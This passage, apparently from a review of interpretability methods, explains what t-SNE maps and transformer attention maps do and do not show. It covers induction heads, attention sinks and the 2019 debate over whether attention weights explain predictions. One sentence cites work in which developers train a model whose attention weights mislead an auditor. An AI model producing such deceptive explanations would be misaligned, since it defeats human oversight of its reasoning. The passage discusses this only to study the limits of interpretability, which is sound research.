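The property behind the impostors is also useful. Suppose two groups of activations have 2,000 coordinates, each with variance 1, and centres that are 10 apart. Squared distances average about 4,000 within a group and 4,100 between groups, so the distances are about 63.2 and 64.0, and the silhouette score is about 0.01. But the groups are 10 standard deviations apart along the line that joins their centres, so a later layer that uses this direction could distinguish them almost perfectly. The noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE removes that shared amount.

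Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit and illustrate it with two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension rose, the distances became more alike, but t-SNE still showed the same two clusters. De Bodt and colleagues give the same reason for preferring neighbour-based methods on such data. They mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model. t-SNE and UMAP separated recognisable topics, such as mathematics and video games. Multidimensional scaling, which tries to reproduce all the distances, produced a blur, and the first two principal components accounted for less than 7 per cent of the variance.

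A map of an impostor can still be right about which cells or articles are closest to one another, because adding a constant doesn't change the order of each point's neighbours. But it misleads people who assume that white space between clusters means large distances.

A t-SNE map looks the same whether the part that all the distances share is noise or real differences between individual inputs. If it is noise that the network doesn't use, the map has cleaned up the data, and its clusters may fairly represent the information available to later layers. If it reflects real differences between inputs, the map has exaggerated the clusters, which may be a minor feature of the activations.

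A boundary that separates the groups doesn't show that they are real if it was fitted only to the points on the map. If 2,638 points are all equally distant from each other, they span 2,637 dimensions, and a flat boundary can separate any grouping of them, including a random one. A probe trained on some activations should also be able to sort new ones it wasn't trained on.

### The dispute over single-cell maps

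Biologists have argued about these maps more openly than machine-learning researchers have, because maps of single cells by gene activity are common throughout their field. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the gene data. The Jaccard distance between the two lists (1 minus the fraction of all listed cells that appear in both) averaged above 0.7. At 0.7, the lists share about 14 of their 30 cells. Some neighbours were lost before t-SNE or UMAP was applied, when PCA reduced the data to 50 dimensions.

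The maps also distorted relations between cell types. Chari and Pachter ranked the other cell types by their distance from each type, and found correlations of 0.4 or less between the rankings on the maps and those in the gene data. They then trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while preserving some of the distances. On two measures, the elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that t-SNE and UMAP maps are counterproductive even for exploration.

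Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected to the two measures, both of which concern distances. They measured how many of a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map were also among its ten nearest in the gene data, and how often those ten neighbours on the map correctly predicted the cell's type.

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | Two-component PCA and elephant |
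|---|---|---|
| Neighbours preserved | 15% to 40% | under 5% |
| Cell type predicted correctly | over 90% | under 62% |

The two teams' findings on neighbours are compatible. If a type has 1,000 cells, a map can replace all ten of a cell's nearest neighbours with other cells of the same type. None of the original neighbours remain, but the new ones still predict the cell's type perfectly. A t-SNE map can therefore be good evidence of which group a cell belongs to even when it is poor evidence of which cells are most like it. Similarly, someone who picks a dot on a map of activations and reads the nearest texts may not be reading the ones whose activations are most similar.

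Results on predicting cell types conflict. Chari and Pachter found that predictions from 50 neighbours were consistently worse on the maps than in higher dimensions, while Lause and colleagues found that predictions on the maps were at least as good as in the full gene data. The two teams used partly different data and different numbers of neighbours, which may explain the conflict.

Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouette scores on the maps than in the gene data, and they suggest that distances in the full data may not be worth preserving. Bergam and colleagues call this gap exaggeration. The gap supports Lause and colleagues only if the cell types are real, and the cell-type labels came from earlier clustering of the data. Chari and Pachter point out that common software uses the same table of neighbours for clustering and mapping, so agreement between the clusters and the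 map doesn't independently confirm either. Lause and colleagues addressed this concern by simulating cells whose types they knew in advance. t-SNE and UMAP separated the true types, but PCA and the elephant-shaped map did not. This is good evidence that t-SNE and UMAP maps are not arbitrary, at least for data like the simulation.

The review by de Bodt and colleagues isn't neutral about whether the maps are useful, because its 21 authors include Kobak and Leland McInnes, one of UMAP's inventors. Its practical advice still agrees with much of the critics' case. It advises readers not to interpret distances between clusters on a t-SNE or UMAP map. It also advises researchers to do their clustering and classification on higher-dimensional data, and to use other means to confirm any pattern they notice before claiming it. Chari and Pachter would accept all of this, but they disagree with the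 review about exploration, which it endorses as a way to find unexpected patterns and errors in the data.

### Measurements to print beside a map

Reporting neighbour preservation would give readers the most direct numerical check on a map of activations. This is the share of each activation's ten nearest neighbours in the full space that are also among its ten nearest on the map. For 2,000 activations, a random arrangement would preserve about 0.5 per cent, so even 30 per cent is far above chance. De Bodt and colleagues warn that such scores are hard to judge on their own, because nobody knows the best possible score for a given data set. The scores are more useful for comparing several maps of the same activations. An average score can also hide a badly distorted region, but colouring each dot by its own score would reveal it. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear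 data embeddings* presents a software package for inspecting distortion on the map itself.

Researchers should report the silhouette score for both the map and the full space, using the same groups. A map score of 0.8 with a full-space score of 0.02 means that the white space comes mostly from t-SNE. The groups can still be real, as the example with 2,000 noisy coordinates shows, so researchers should also report a probe's accuracy on new activations. The groups should come from labels or from clustering in the full space, because groups drawn around clumps on the map will get a high map score whatever the data are like.

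Comparing maps made with several random seeds and perplexities reveals other errors, such as the clumps that t-SNE draws from pure noise at a perplexity of 2. Chari and Pachter saw cell populations that seemed to exist in only one experimental condition at one setting but in both conditions at another. De Bodt and colleagues ask researchers to report the software version and the range of settings they tried. Comparing settings doesn't reveal an impostor dataset, though, because its maps match the original's at every perplexity.

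Hubs need a separate check, which is to count how often each activation appears among the ten nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always ten, so an activation with a count in the hundreds is worth inspecting, and it is easy to redraw the map without it.

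## What one attention map measures

An attention map shows exactly how one head, in one layer, divided its weight among the positions in one text. Each row belongs to a token that the head is updating, and each column to a token it can draw on. Unlike a PCA plot or a t-SNE map, it involves no projection, and the network computed and used every number in the grid. People misread the map when they treat the weights as the amount each word contributed, or assume that one head represents the whole model.

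### Heads that follow grammatical relations

The weights of some heads closely match grammar. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested all 144 heads of BERT on newspaper text with labelled grammatical relations. For each word, they treated the other word with the largest weight as the head's prediction. They compared each head's predictions with those of the best fixed rule, such as "always pick the word two places to the left".

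| Relation | Best head | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| "the" or "a" and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun that modifies another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The heads for determiners and direct objects clearly do more than pick a nearby position. The same isn't clear of the head for noun modifiers, because a rule that always picks the next word does just as well. A map of that head would still look grammatical on most sentences, so the comparison with a fixed rule matters.

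No single attention head follows grammar in general, but the heads together contain more grammatical information than any one of them. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier that combined the weights of all the heads, using word vectors to decide which heads to rely on for each pair of words. It correctly identified the word that governs another in 77 per cent of cases, far more often than the same classifier did with a BERT whose layers above the word vectors had random weights.

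The labels confirm that these heads have the arrangement the maps suggest, but Clark and colleagues did not switch the heads off, so this doesn't show that BERT's predictions depend on it.

### Induction heads

Researchers have both attention patterns and intervention results for induction heads. These heads continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the score of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism that uses two heads in different layers. It works as follows on the sequence "plum nine rope plum nine".

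1. In an earlier layer, one head gives its weight to the token just before the current one and copies information about it. The residual stream at "rope" now also records that "nine" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head updates the second "nine". Its query matches the key of a token that "nine" preceded, so the largest weight falls on "rope".
3. The head copies "rope" and raises its score as the next token.

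On the map, the row for the second "plum" has its bright cell at the first "nine", and the row for the second "nine" has its bright cell at "rope". If a block of 50 random tokens occurs twice, these cells form a stripe parallel to the diagonal, 49 positions back. The tokens are random so that neither grammar nor knowledge of the world can produce the stripe. (A head that always looked 49 positions back would produce it too, which is a reason to vary the length of the block.)

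Olsson and colleagues require two properties of an induction head. It must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise that following token's score. An attention map can show only the first property.

To find out what induction heads do for a model, the researchers measured how much better it predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage appeared abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. One-layer models developed neither. When the researchers changed the keys so that each could include information about the previous token, one-layer models gained the advantage too. In small models without feed-forward blocks, switching off the induction heads removed almost all of the advantage. The researchers did not run this test on their largest models, so the evidence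 there was correlational.

Later ablations support the same conclusion for repeated patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used artificial sequences that a model can predict only from patterns earlier in the text. Setting all induction heads to zero reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and made a model of 3 billion much worse. Removing as many other heads at random made little difference. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found a fairly simple structure in the weight matrices that implement induction heads, and showed that only three directions in the space of weights account for the heads' appearance in a simplified transformer.

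The wider claim, that induction heads explain how models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, has weaker support. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs summarize the task. Researchers identify function vector heads by intervention. They give the model examples with shuffled answers, replace one head's output with its average over intact examples, and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers.

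Across 12 models, induction heads and function vector heads were mostly different heads, but a head that scored high as one kind tended to score fairly high as the other. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the strongest function vector heads, models above a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy on few-example tasks as when random heads were removed. Removing function vector heads but keeping the strongest induction heads lowered accuracy much more. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, removing induction heads had the larger effect in all but the smallest models. So the stripe on the map correctly identifies heads that continue repeated text, but it is a poor guide to which heads matter for learning a task from examples.

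### Why a large weight can contribute little

As the example with "the cat sleeps" showed, the weights leave out the value vectors. Because the output matrix is linear, one can apply it to each value vector before adding them up, which gives

output of the head = Σⱼ (weight of token j) × (transformed value vector of token j)

Token j contributes one term to this sum, and that term's length is the attention weight times the length of the token's transformed vector. Suppose a head can attend to three tokens.

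| Token | Weight | Length of transformed value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |

Token A dominates the attention map, but B contributes more than seven times as much as A to the output, and even C contributes slightly more than A.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these lengths in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Clark and colleagues had found that the separator, a special token that marks the end of each passage, took more than half of the attention weight in layers 6 to 10, although an even spread would give about 1/64 to a token that occurs twice among 128. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's contribution was small. The larger the weight a head gave to a separator, the shorter the transformed vector tended to be, with a rank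 correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06, so weight and length were almost unrelated.

Maps of ordinary words are less misleading than maps dominated by separators and punctuation, though still imprecise. Within a head, the length of the transformed vectors typically varied by about 22 per cent around its average. Much of this variation followed word frequency. Common words had shorter vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length), but their attention weights were no smaller than those of rare words. The shorter vectors reduce the contribution of words like "the" in BERT, and the map doesn't show this because it plots only the weights.

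The same team tested the method against human word alignments, using a German-to-English translation model. They paired each English word with the German word that had either the largest weight or the largest contribution. They also tried two ways of labelling the rows, because at each step the model takes in the English word it has just produced and predicts the next one, so a row could belong to either word. The table gives the error rate in the best layer.

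| Row labelled with | Largest weight | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The word the model predicts | 47.7% | 41.4% |
| The word the model takes in | 29.8% | 25.0% |

Using contributions reduced the errors in both cases, but correcting the labels reduced them far more. An attention map can show accurate numbers next to the wrong words. With both corrections, the model's error rate was between those of two dedicated alignment programs, 28.4 and 21.0 per cent.

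Length is also an imperfect measure, because long contributions can cancel each other or point in a direction that later layers ignore. Different weights can also give exactly the same output. If three value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give (0.5, 0.5). Such alternative weights always exist when the text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has numbers. A value vector in a BERT head has 64 numbers, so they exist for any text of 66 tokens or more. Brunner and colleagues proposed a corrected map, called effective attention, that removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output.

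### Attention sinks

The separator in BERT is an attention sink. Sinks arise partly because softmax weights must add up to 1. Suppose a head can attend to ten tokens and none is relevant, so all ten scaled scores are 0. Each token gets a weight of 0.1, and the head adds an average of ten irrelevant vectors to the residual stream. If the first token has a score of 5 instead, it gets 94 per cent of the weight and each of the others gets 0.6 per cent. If that token's value vector is also short, the head adds almost nothing.

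Clark and colleagues had suggested that BERT uses the separator in this way. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. From layer 5 on, small changes to the attention weight on separators barely affected BERT's predictions. In models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token, which every later token can attend to. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that this token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, even though its residual stream contains massive activations, the outliers that can dominate a PCA plot.

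Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the name "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, after a practical failure. When they limited Llama-2-13B to the most recent 1,024 tokens of a long book to save memory, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to 5,158. When they kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning.

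A token can therefore contribute almost no content and still be essential. In the example with ten tokens, removing the sink raises each of the other weights from 0.6 to 11 per cent, and the head starts writing the irrelevant average at nearly full strength. The damage varies between models, however. With a window of 2,048 tokens, losing the first tokens raised the perplexity of Falcon-7B only from 12.1 to 17.9.

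The requirement that attention weights add up to 1 only partly explains sinks. Xiao and colleagues also trained a small model with an extra 1 in the denominator of the softmax, which lets the weights add up to less than 1. That model still needed several initial tokens to predict well, whereas a model trained with a dedicated placeholder at the start of every text needed only the placeholder.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that models benefit from heads that do nothing. Attention mixes information between tokens, and they argue that too much mixing over many layers makes the tokens' activations too similar to be useful, and that sinks slow this mixing. If so, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks, and both predictions held.

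| Model | Attention heads | Heads that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78.3% |

In small models trained for the study, attention sinks were almost absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and became common as the texts got longer.

Their more direct test is harder to interpret. They changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the other tokens' activations when they removed the marker that begins every text. But some of the extra spread may come from general damage, because the model had always seen this marker. In one of their small models, removing the marker eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

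A head in Gemma's first layer shows how a sink can hide a head's function. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head gives it nearly all the weight. Otherwise, it gives the weight to the first token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token the shortest. On a text with few apostrophes, the map is mostly a bright first column, and the head's function appears only in the few rows that differ.

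People often delete that column and rescale the rest, which can make an almost idle head appear to link two words strongly. For example, a row with weights of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 becomes 0.6 and 0.4.

Changing the architecture can remove most of the sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the token it is updating. The first token's average share of the weight fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and in one layer from 83 to 4 per cent. The gated models also predicted text slightly better. This is good evidence that sinks let a head do nothing, because the weight on the first token largely disappeared once the model had another way to shut a head off. It also suggests that models don't need the sink itself, though they may still need some way to limit mixing.

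An attention map of a gated model can overstate a contribution because it doesn't include the gate. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 4 would normally contribute 3.2, but a gate of 0.02 reduces that to 0.064.

Sinks are still the norm. *Surgery* (2026) describes them as ubiquitous in small and large language models, and uses them to limit the harm from fine-tuning on dangerous data. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim in its title, based on tasks that depend on a trigger. Gated models don't refute that claim, because the gate adds something that a plain softmax head lacks.

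### Bright patches in images

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and treat each as a token, so an attention map can be laid over the image. In many large models, some of the brightest patches fall on empty sky or plain background. In 2023 Darcet and colleagues traced these to tokens with unusually long activation vectors. The tokens held little information about their own patch but a good deal about the whole image, which suggests that the network reuses uninformative patches for internal storage. When the researchers trained models with a few extra tokens that belong to no patch, called registers, the bright spots largely disappeared from the background. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues got a similar effect without retraining by moving the unusual activations onto an added, untrained token.

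Unlike the first-token sink in a language model, which usually contributes little, these bright background patches may contribute useful information unrelated to the background.

Other researchers clean up the map without changing the model. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) combines attention across layers separately for each head, keeps only values well above that head's average, and adds up the results. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the filtered maps correlated slightly better with where people looked than maps from a standard method that averages the heads (0.45 against 0.41). They also did slightly better when the researchers deleted the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the model's answer. Both gains were small compared with the variation between images. The filter relies on rare, strong values marking important regions, but a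 storage patch in an empty sky also has rare, strong values and could well pass through.

### Deep layers and averages over heads

The labels on an attention map become less reliable with depth. In the first layer, the column "rope" refers to a vector that contains little besides the word and perhaps its position. In later layers, the vector at that position also contains whatever earlier heads have copied there. The induction head gives its weight to "rope" because an earlier head stored information about "nine" at that position, so it would be wrong to read the bright cell as a link between the meanings of the two words.

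Brunner and colleagues could still largely identify the original token from BERT's activations, though less well in deeper layers, even as information from other tokens mixed in strongly. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, a review of how transformers fail, describe a study by Voita and colleagues in which models trained like BERT partly lost each token's identity in early layers and rebuilt it in the last ones. A column label in the middle layers of such a network is therefore best read as the name of a position.

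Averaging the heads of a layer into one map hides the specialised ones. Suppose one head out of twelve gives 0.9 of its weight to a word's verb, while the other eleven give the verb 0.02 and the separator 0.6. The averaged map gives the verb about 0.09 and the separator at least 0.55. In a model like Llama 3.1 405B, where more than three quarters of the heads are strong sinks, an average over all heads would mostly show attention to the first token.

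Showing a single head avoids this problem but makes it easy to pick one that happens to fit the claim. If each of BERT's 144 heads had a 2 per cent chance of matching some grammatical relation in a given sentence by accident, about three would match on average. Clark and colleagues' scores are less prone to this because they come from a large body of labelled text. A map of one sentence is much more informative alongside such a score for the same head.

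## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

People often use an attention map to explain why a model gave a particular answer. If a classifier rates a film review as negative and puts most of its attention weight on "waste", the map seems to show that "waste" was the reason. Three papers from 2019 tested this reading, and their conclusions sound opposed largely because they tested different claims about it.

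### One set of weights before the output

The three papers mostly used recurrent networks, not transformers. In these classifiers an encoder, usually an LSTM that reads the text word by word in both directions, gives each word a vector hₜ that also reflects the words around it. A single attention layer assigns each word a weight αₜ and adds up the weighted vectors. For a yes-or-no task, the output layer multiplies that sum by a vector θ, which gives

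s = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + …, where sₜ = θ·hₜ
probability of "yes" = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

Each word has one score, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of the scores. Suppose the text is "what a waste" and "yes" means a favourable review. The table compares an encoder that spreads the meaning of "waste" to its neighbours with one that processes each word separately. In each case, one word has a weight of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each.

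| Encoder | Scores of "what", "a", "waste" | Probability, most weight on "waste" | Probability, most weight on "what" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads information | −4.4, −4.6, −5.0 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| Keeps words separate | 0.2, 0.1, −6.0 | 0.008 | 0.394 |

With the first encoder, the weights hardly matter because every word's vector already contains the bad news.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

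Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They trained models to classify film reviews, news, tweets and hospital discharge summaries, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with two other measures. The gradient measures how much the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. The paper compared the resulting word rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, a tau of 0.37 means that two rankings agree on the order of about 69 per cent of word pairs.

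| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and gradient, words encoded separately | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65 to 0.66 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.65 to 0.66 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38 to 0.44 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42 to 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42 to 0.44 |
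| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

(Ranges cover the two classes of a task.)

With an LSTM, attention agrees only weakly with the gradient and leave-one-out measures. Jain and Wallace don't treat either measure as the truth, and they concede that a long tail of irrelevant words could add noise to the rankings. But the LSTM is a more likely cause, because it mixes words together before the attention layer weighs them. Noise should also have lowered the agreement for the simpler encoder and the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out. Yet the gradient and leave-one-out agreed more closely than attention and leave-one-out did, by more than 0.2 on average.

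### Different weights, nearly the same prediction

Jain and Wallace also shuffled the attention weights of trained classifiers while leaving the word vectors unchanged. They did this 100 times for each text and took the median change in the prediction, which was often tiny even when one word had held most of the weight. For one negative film review, in which "waste" stood out on the attention map, the median change was 0.006.

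For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 0.69 and reaches its maximum when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the search got close to that maximum. In the review above, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the probability of a favourable review stayed at 0.01.

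The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the classifier predicted that a patient was diabetic, changing the attention weights did change the prediction, probably because the evidence was in a few telltale words.

### Removing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of what information those vectors contain from other words. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. In the main design, one attention layer combines word vectors into sentence vectors, and another combines those into a document vector. Serrano and Smith set a sentence's weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and reran the output layer.

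Removing the sentence with the most attention weight changed the decision in 9 to 14 per cent of texts, depending on the data set, compared with about 2 to 5 per cent for a random other sentence. The ranking is therefore informative, but in the great majority of texts the top sentence was not necessary for the decision, even in Amazon reviews, which average only 4.3 sentences. A text can make the same point several times, in which case no single sentence is necessary.

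Serrano and Smith allowed for such repetition by removing items from the top of the ranking down until the decision changed. They did the same with a ranking by gradient, which measures how much a small change in each attention weight affects the model's output. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. In all 16 classifiers whose encoders mixed neighbouring words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Classifiers that applied attention directly to hundreds of words often kept their decision until most of the words had been removed.

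Without a mixing encoder, far fewer removals were enough, and attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This matches Jain and Wallace's result for words encoded separately. The weights were clearer, but accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 63.0 to 58.6 per cent in the sentence-based design.

### Training a whole network on different weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained network computes its weights with the same parameters for every text, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text separately, without requiring that any network be able to produce them.

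Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether attention matters for these tasks by training classifiers that had to give every word equal weight. On two news tasks, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, so they dropped both tasks. One of them is the hockey and baseball task, where Jain and Wallace had found the lowest correlations. Those low correlations are weak evidence about attention in general, because the classifier did almost as well with equal weights.

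They also trained eight classifiers from different random starting points. The attention weights were similar each time on single sentences from film reviews, but varied a good deal for patients without diabetes. That variation makes it less surprising that a deliberate search could find very different weights for those patients.

Finally, they trained new networks to reproduce the original's predictions while keeping their attention weights as far from the original's as possible. One setting controls how strongly training rewards the difference, and the table uses the same value for all four tasks.

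| Task | F1, ordinary attention | F1, equal weights | F1, trained to differ | Divergence from ordinary weights (maximum 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.646 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.576 |
| Single sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.623 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.615 |

On film reviews, a complete network can be as accurate as the original with very different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this supports Jain and Wallace, but they show that searching text by text exaggerated how freely the weights can vary. On the diabetes data, weights this different reduce accuracy more than removing attention does.

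Their last test used a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation. They fixed its attention weights to values it had not learned itself and measured its F1 score.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
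| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights helped more than any others except on anaemia, where the alternative weights did equally well and were also closer to the ordinary ones. Ordinary training therefore directs attention towards informative words, but a word can be informative about the right answer even if this particular LSTM didn't rely on it. Conversely, one of the networks trained to differ predicted well on film reviews with weights that harmed the performance of a classifier that saw the words separately.

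### The only explanation, a faithful one or a plausible one

Jain and Wallace's alternative weights show that an attention map isn't the only possible explanation of a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that people offer a map as one explanation among several. If three sentences would each justify a negative verdict, a map that highlights one of them isn't wrong. Jain and Wallace had allowed for this, but argued that a model should then highlight all three.

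Researchers still use attention weights as one of several possible explanations of a prediction. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses the weights on sentences of a legal case this way, and tests them by removing the sentences with the highest weights to see whether the prediction changes.

An attention map is faithful if it highlights the words on which the prediction depends. The correlations and the removal tests examine this directly and show that we can't assume a map is faithful when an encoder has mixed the words. Maps are more faithful for simple encoders and for tasks that a few words decide. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results don't overturn this, because their test with the simple classifier measured how informative the words were, not whether the prediction depended on them. The two teams disagree mainly about how much a network's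 attention weights can change without affecting its predictions, and the networks trained as a whole are the better evidence on that question.

None of the three papers tested whether people find the maps convincing. Even a convincing map may still be unfaithful. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) showed that developers can train a model to make accurate predictions with attention weights that mislead an auditor.

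### What carries over to transformers

The numbers from 2019 don't carry over to transformers. In the recurrent classifiers, everything the output layer received had passed through one set of attention weights. BERT has 144 heads, and its residual stream carries information past all of them. If changing one head's weights doesn't change the prediction, the other heads may have compensated. Serrano and Smith warned that multi-headed attention and self-attention, in which every token gets its own set of weights, might behave differently.

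The reasons behind the results do apply to transformers. Alternative weights with the same output exist for any text that is long enough relative to the dimension of the value vectors. Transformers also mix information between words before weighing them, and every layer adds to the mixing. The formula for the attention scores seems to matter less, because Jain and Wallace got comparable results with the scaled dot product that transformers use.

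### Bracket languages

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied real transformers on nested brackets such as "[()]" because the task is simple enough for proofs. Friedman and colleagues used a similar task. One might expect a bright cell in the attention map at the latest unmatched open bracket, and some earlier work had found this pattern.

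Wen and colleagues proved that the task doesn't require it. They considered two-layer networks whose first layer records only each bracket's type and depth. A pair that has already closed should have no effect on later predictions, so its two contributions to the second layer's output must cancel. This restricts the attention weights only slightly. The ratio between the pair's two weights must be the same whichever bracket the head is updating, and the value vectors can then be set so that the contributions cancel.

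Take the sequence "[()", where the next closing bracket must be "]". The table shows two heads that could supply this information.

| Head | Weights on "[", "(", ")" | Value vectors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0.33, 0) |
| B | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −2) | (0.1, 0) |

Normalisation then removes the difference in length, so both heads pass on the same information. Head A's map is blank, and head B's is brightest at a bracket that no longer matters. Wen and colleagues prove that a network with uniform attention can handle sequences of any length, and the networks of this kind that they trained were over 99 per cent accurate.

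Ordinary training doesn't reliably favour a readable attention pattern. Researchers trained two-layer networks with one head per layer from 40 random starting points, and all were at least 97 per cent accurate at choosing the closing bracket. On a sequence of 16 brackets, the summed squared difference between two networks' attention maps averaged 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random maps. When the researchers fixed the first layer to record only each bracket's type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24, so a tightly constrained design can make the maps consistent.

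The attention maps were less informative than how well the closed bracket pairs cancelled out. Networks with better cancellation tended to do better on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as the training sequences, and a training penalty that encouraged cancellation improved the networks' accuracy. Measuring cancellation requires the value vectors as well as the attention weights.

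These proofs show that a network can solve a task perfectly while its attention map reveals nothing about how it does so. However, they concern a small artificial language and don't rule out readable attention heads in language models. Researchers have found some in those models and confirmed their function by ablation.

### What readers make of the maps

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, tested attention maps on people who might use them. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research abstracts by type of study, such as randomised trial or systematic review. The interface showed them a label predicted by XLNet, a transformer with an F1 score of 0.97 on this task. It displayed the model's attention as background colour, text brightness or a bar under each word, and sometimes left it out.

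After each abstract, the experts rated how helpful the highlighted words and the model's stated probability were, from 1 (not helpful) to 5. The probability averaged above 4 for every type of study, but the highlighting scored much lower. The experts rated bars lowest, even though bars allow the most exact comparison of weights. For systematic reviews, bars averaged 1.75 and background colour 2.58; for randomised trials, bars averaged 1.62 and text brightness 2.34.

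On a standard workload questionnaire, the five participants reported less mental demand with background colour than with plain text (37.2 against 46.1), but slightly more frustration (30.3 against 27.8). These differences mean little with so few people and such varied answers. The low ratings for highlighting are harder to dismiss, although they apply to only one kind of map. Carvallo and colleagues averaged all the heads in the last layer, which can hide a specialised head's pattern when other heads attend mostly to separators. They also measured how helpful the display seemed, which isn't the same as whether it improved decisions.

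### Intervening on heads

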